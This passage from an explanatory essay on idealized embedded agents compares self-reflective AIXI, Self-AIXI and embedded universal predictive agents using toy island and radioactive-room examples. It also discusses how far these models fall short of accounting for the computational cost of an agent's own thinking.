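One advantage of self-reflective AIXI is that it can learn that its hardware may not carry out the actions it chooses. At the door of the radioactive room, where the robot drops its container half the time, self-reflective AIXI predicts what it will do inside from what it has done there before. It expects an average of −20, so it stays out, as hardened AIXI does.

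Self-reflective AIXI is an incomplete remedy because it assumes that its current action will be the one it chooses. If a fault always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI can learn to choose the wrong one so that the hardware carries out the right one. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants, so the hardware carries out the other one. Wyeth considers this reasonable because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control. If the hardware occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one, or always ignores the choice, Wyeth argues that self-reflective AIXI still chooses as well as it can once it has learned to predict its world.

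#### Trusting yourself to do what?

Wyeth marks the self-trust theorem for this agent as "currently broken". The theorem states that, in a deterministic environment, the agent comes arbitrarily close to the best policy if it is sure enough that it is self-reflective AIXI in that environment. Cycle by cycle, the proof replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with the value of its best later actions. This step fails if the agent underestimates the value of actions it doesn't take.

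The two islands show how this can happen. Suppose that self-reflective AIXI stays on land, and that the agent gives 99.9 per cent of its prior to the hypothesis that it behaves as self-reflective AIXI does and 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that it jumps and then sinks 2 per cent of the time. To work out the value of jumping, the agent has to assume that it jumps. This rules out the first hypothesis and moves all the weight to the second, under which jumping is worth −10.2. The agent therefore stays on land, as it was almost certain it would, and it would do the same at any level of confidence short of certainty.

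But suppose self-reflective AIXI jumps and swims. Both hypotheses then predict the jump, so they keep their weights, and jumping is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10.2, or about 9.98. The agent therefore jumps, as it expected. Both outcomes are consistent, as they are for a program that does whatever the oracle predicts. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that it might be repaired with specially chosen "cooperative" oracles.

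### Planning a few steps further

In embedded universal predictive intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, agents also use one mixture for themselves and their world. They call each hypothesis a universe because it describes both. A single mixture can make it easier to learn about similar agents. Suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and its world contains a copy of that policy. If the copy is described separately, it takes another 100 bits, and the standard bound on the total prediction error is about 200 bits. If 10 bits are enough to specify "the same policy again", the bound for a joint description is about 110 bits. This doesn't prove that the agent learns faster, because both numbers are only upper limits.

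These agents can plan k steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. As an agent learns to predict its own k-step plans, its predictions come to include the benefits of that planning, so planning another k steps on top of them is like planning 2k steps ahead. A larger k helps the swimmer, because a two-step planner chooses its action in the water as well as on land. But a two-step planner also chooses the robot's action inside the radioactive room, where the hardware may not carry it out.

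| | Swimmer on the island | Robot at the radioactive room |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | Stays on land and gets 0 | Stays out and gets 0 |
| Two-step planner | Swims across and gets 10 | Goes in and gets −20 on average |

Each planner makes one good decision and one bad one. The more actions an agent plans for itself, the more it relies on the assumption that its hardware will carry them out.

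Two steps would not be enough if the crossing took ten strokes and the agent feared sinking at any of them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if k grows without limit and the agent's calculations become more and more accurate, the agent ends up close to a best response according to its own beliefs, even without the off-policy condition. But this brings back the search that Self-AIXI avoided, which grows exponentially with k. The theorem allows k to grow at any speed, so it doesn't establish how much planning is worth the computation.

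Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, called a reflective universal inductor. It answers queries about the predictions of one mixture, whose programs may query it in turn. It doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that never finish, which keeps it closer to Solomonoff's method. But all agents that use it must share the same prior, and a program must fix the maximum number of queries it will make before producing each bit of output. This requirement rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon.

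### Thinking that costs nothing

None of these agents accounts for the time and computation its own thinking uses. They differ in how well they represent themselves and how well they plan.

| Agent | Can it represent itself? | Does it plan well? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | It can represent other agents like itself, but treats its own actions as free choices | Best according to its own prior, though it may explore too little |
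| Self-AIXI | It predicts its own actions, but learns about itself and its world separately | Approaches AIXI under a condition that nobody has shown to hold |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes, including some hardware faults | No general proof, and it may refuse to jump |
| Embedded agents with growing k | Yes, including similarities to other agents | Approaches a best response according to its own beliefs |

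The researchers acknowledge that these models are idealized. Fallenstein and colleagues call perfect reasoning an unrealistic assumption and write that real agents "must necessarily be boundedly rational reasoners". Leike and colleagues describe their results as "purely theoretical". Wyeth writes that "AIXI just isn't computationally bounded" and that "eventually we must move beyond this idealized setting" of reflective oracles.

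A stopping rule weighs the benefit of more thinking against the time and computation it takes. An oracle's answer takes neither, and on average it can't make the decision worse as long as nobody else reacts to the agent having asked, so the agent should always ask. Once the agent knows which action is best, it has nothing left to calculate and never has to settle for a guess.

An oracle also answers every question immediately, whether an ordinary computer would need a second or longer than the age of the universe. The agent therefore has no reason to learn which questions are hard, save its results or look for shortcuts. Wyeth notes that an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. The oracle's computation doesn't happen in the agent's world, so it can't heat the thermometer in Soares's game.

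The limit on questions to the reflective universal inductor doesn't penalize computation, because each program can set its own limit arbitrarily high and reaching it doesn't reduce the agent's rewards. Meulemans and colleagues introduced the limit for technical reasons, and it still allows infinite computations.

Wyeth deliberately ignored how much computation thinking takes, reasoning that some problems of embedded agents, such as damage to their code, have little to do with limited computing power. But every agent in a computationally limited world is itself limited, so Wyeth admits the approach risks producing a "theory of nothing". One could treat the ideal agent as the limit of real agents with more and more computing power, but the result might then depend on whether the agent's computing power or its world's grows faster.

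Replacing the oracle with Leike and colleagues' approximation would make thinking require a lot of computation again. Going from stage 10 to stage 11 adds one question and a little precision but multiplies the number of possible tables by about two million. The agent would have to decide whether predicting itself better was worth the extra search, but neither the oracle's definition nor the convergence theorems include a penalty for computation that it could weigh against the benefit.
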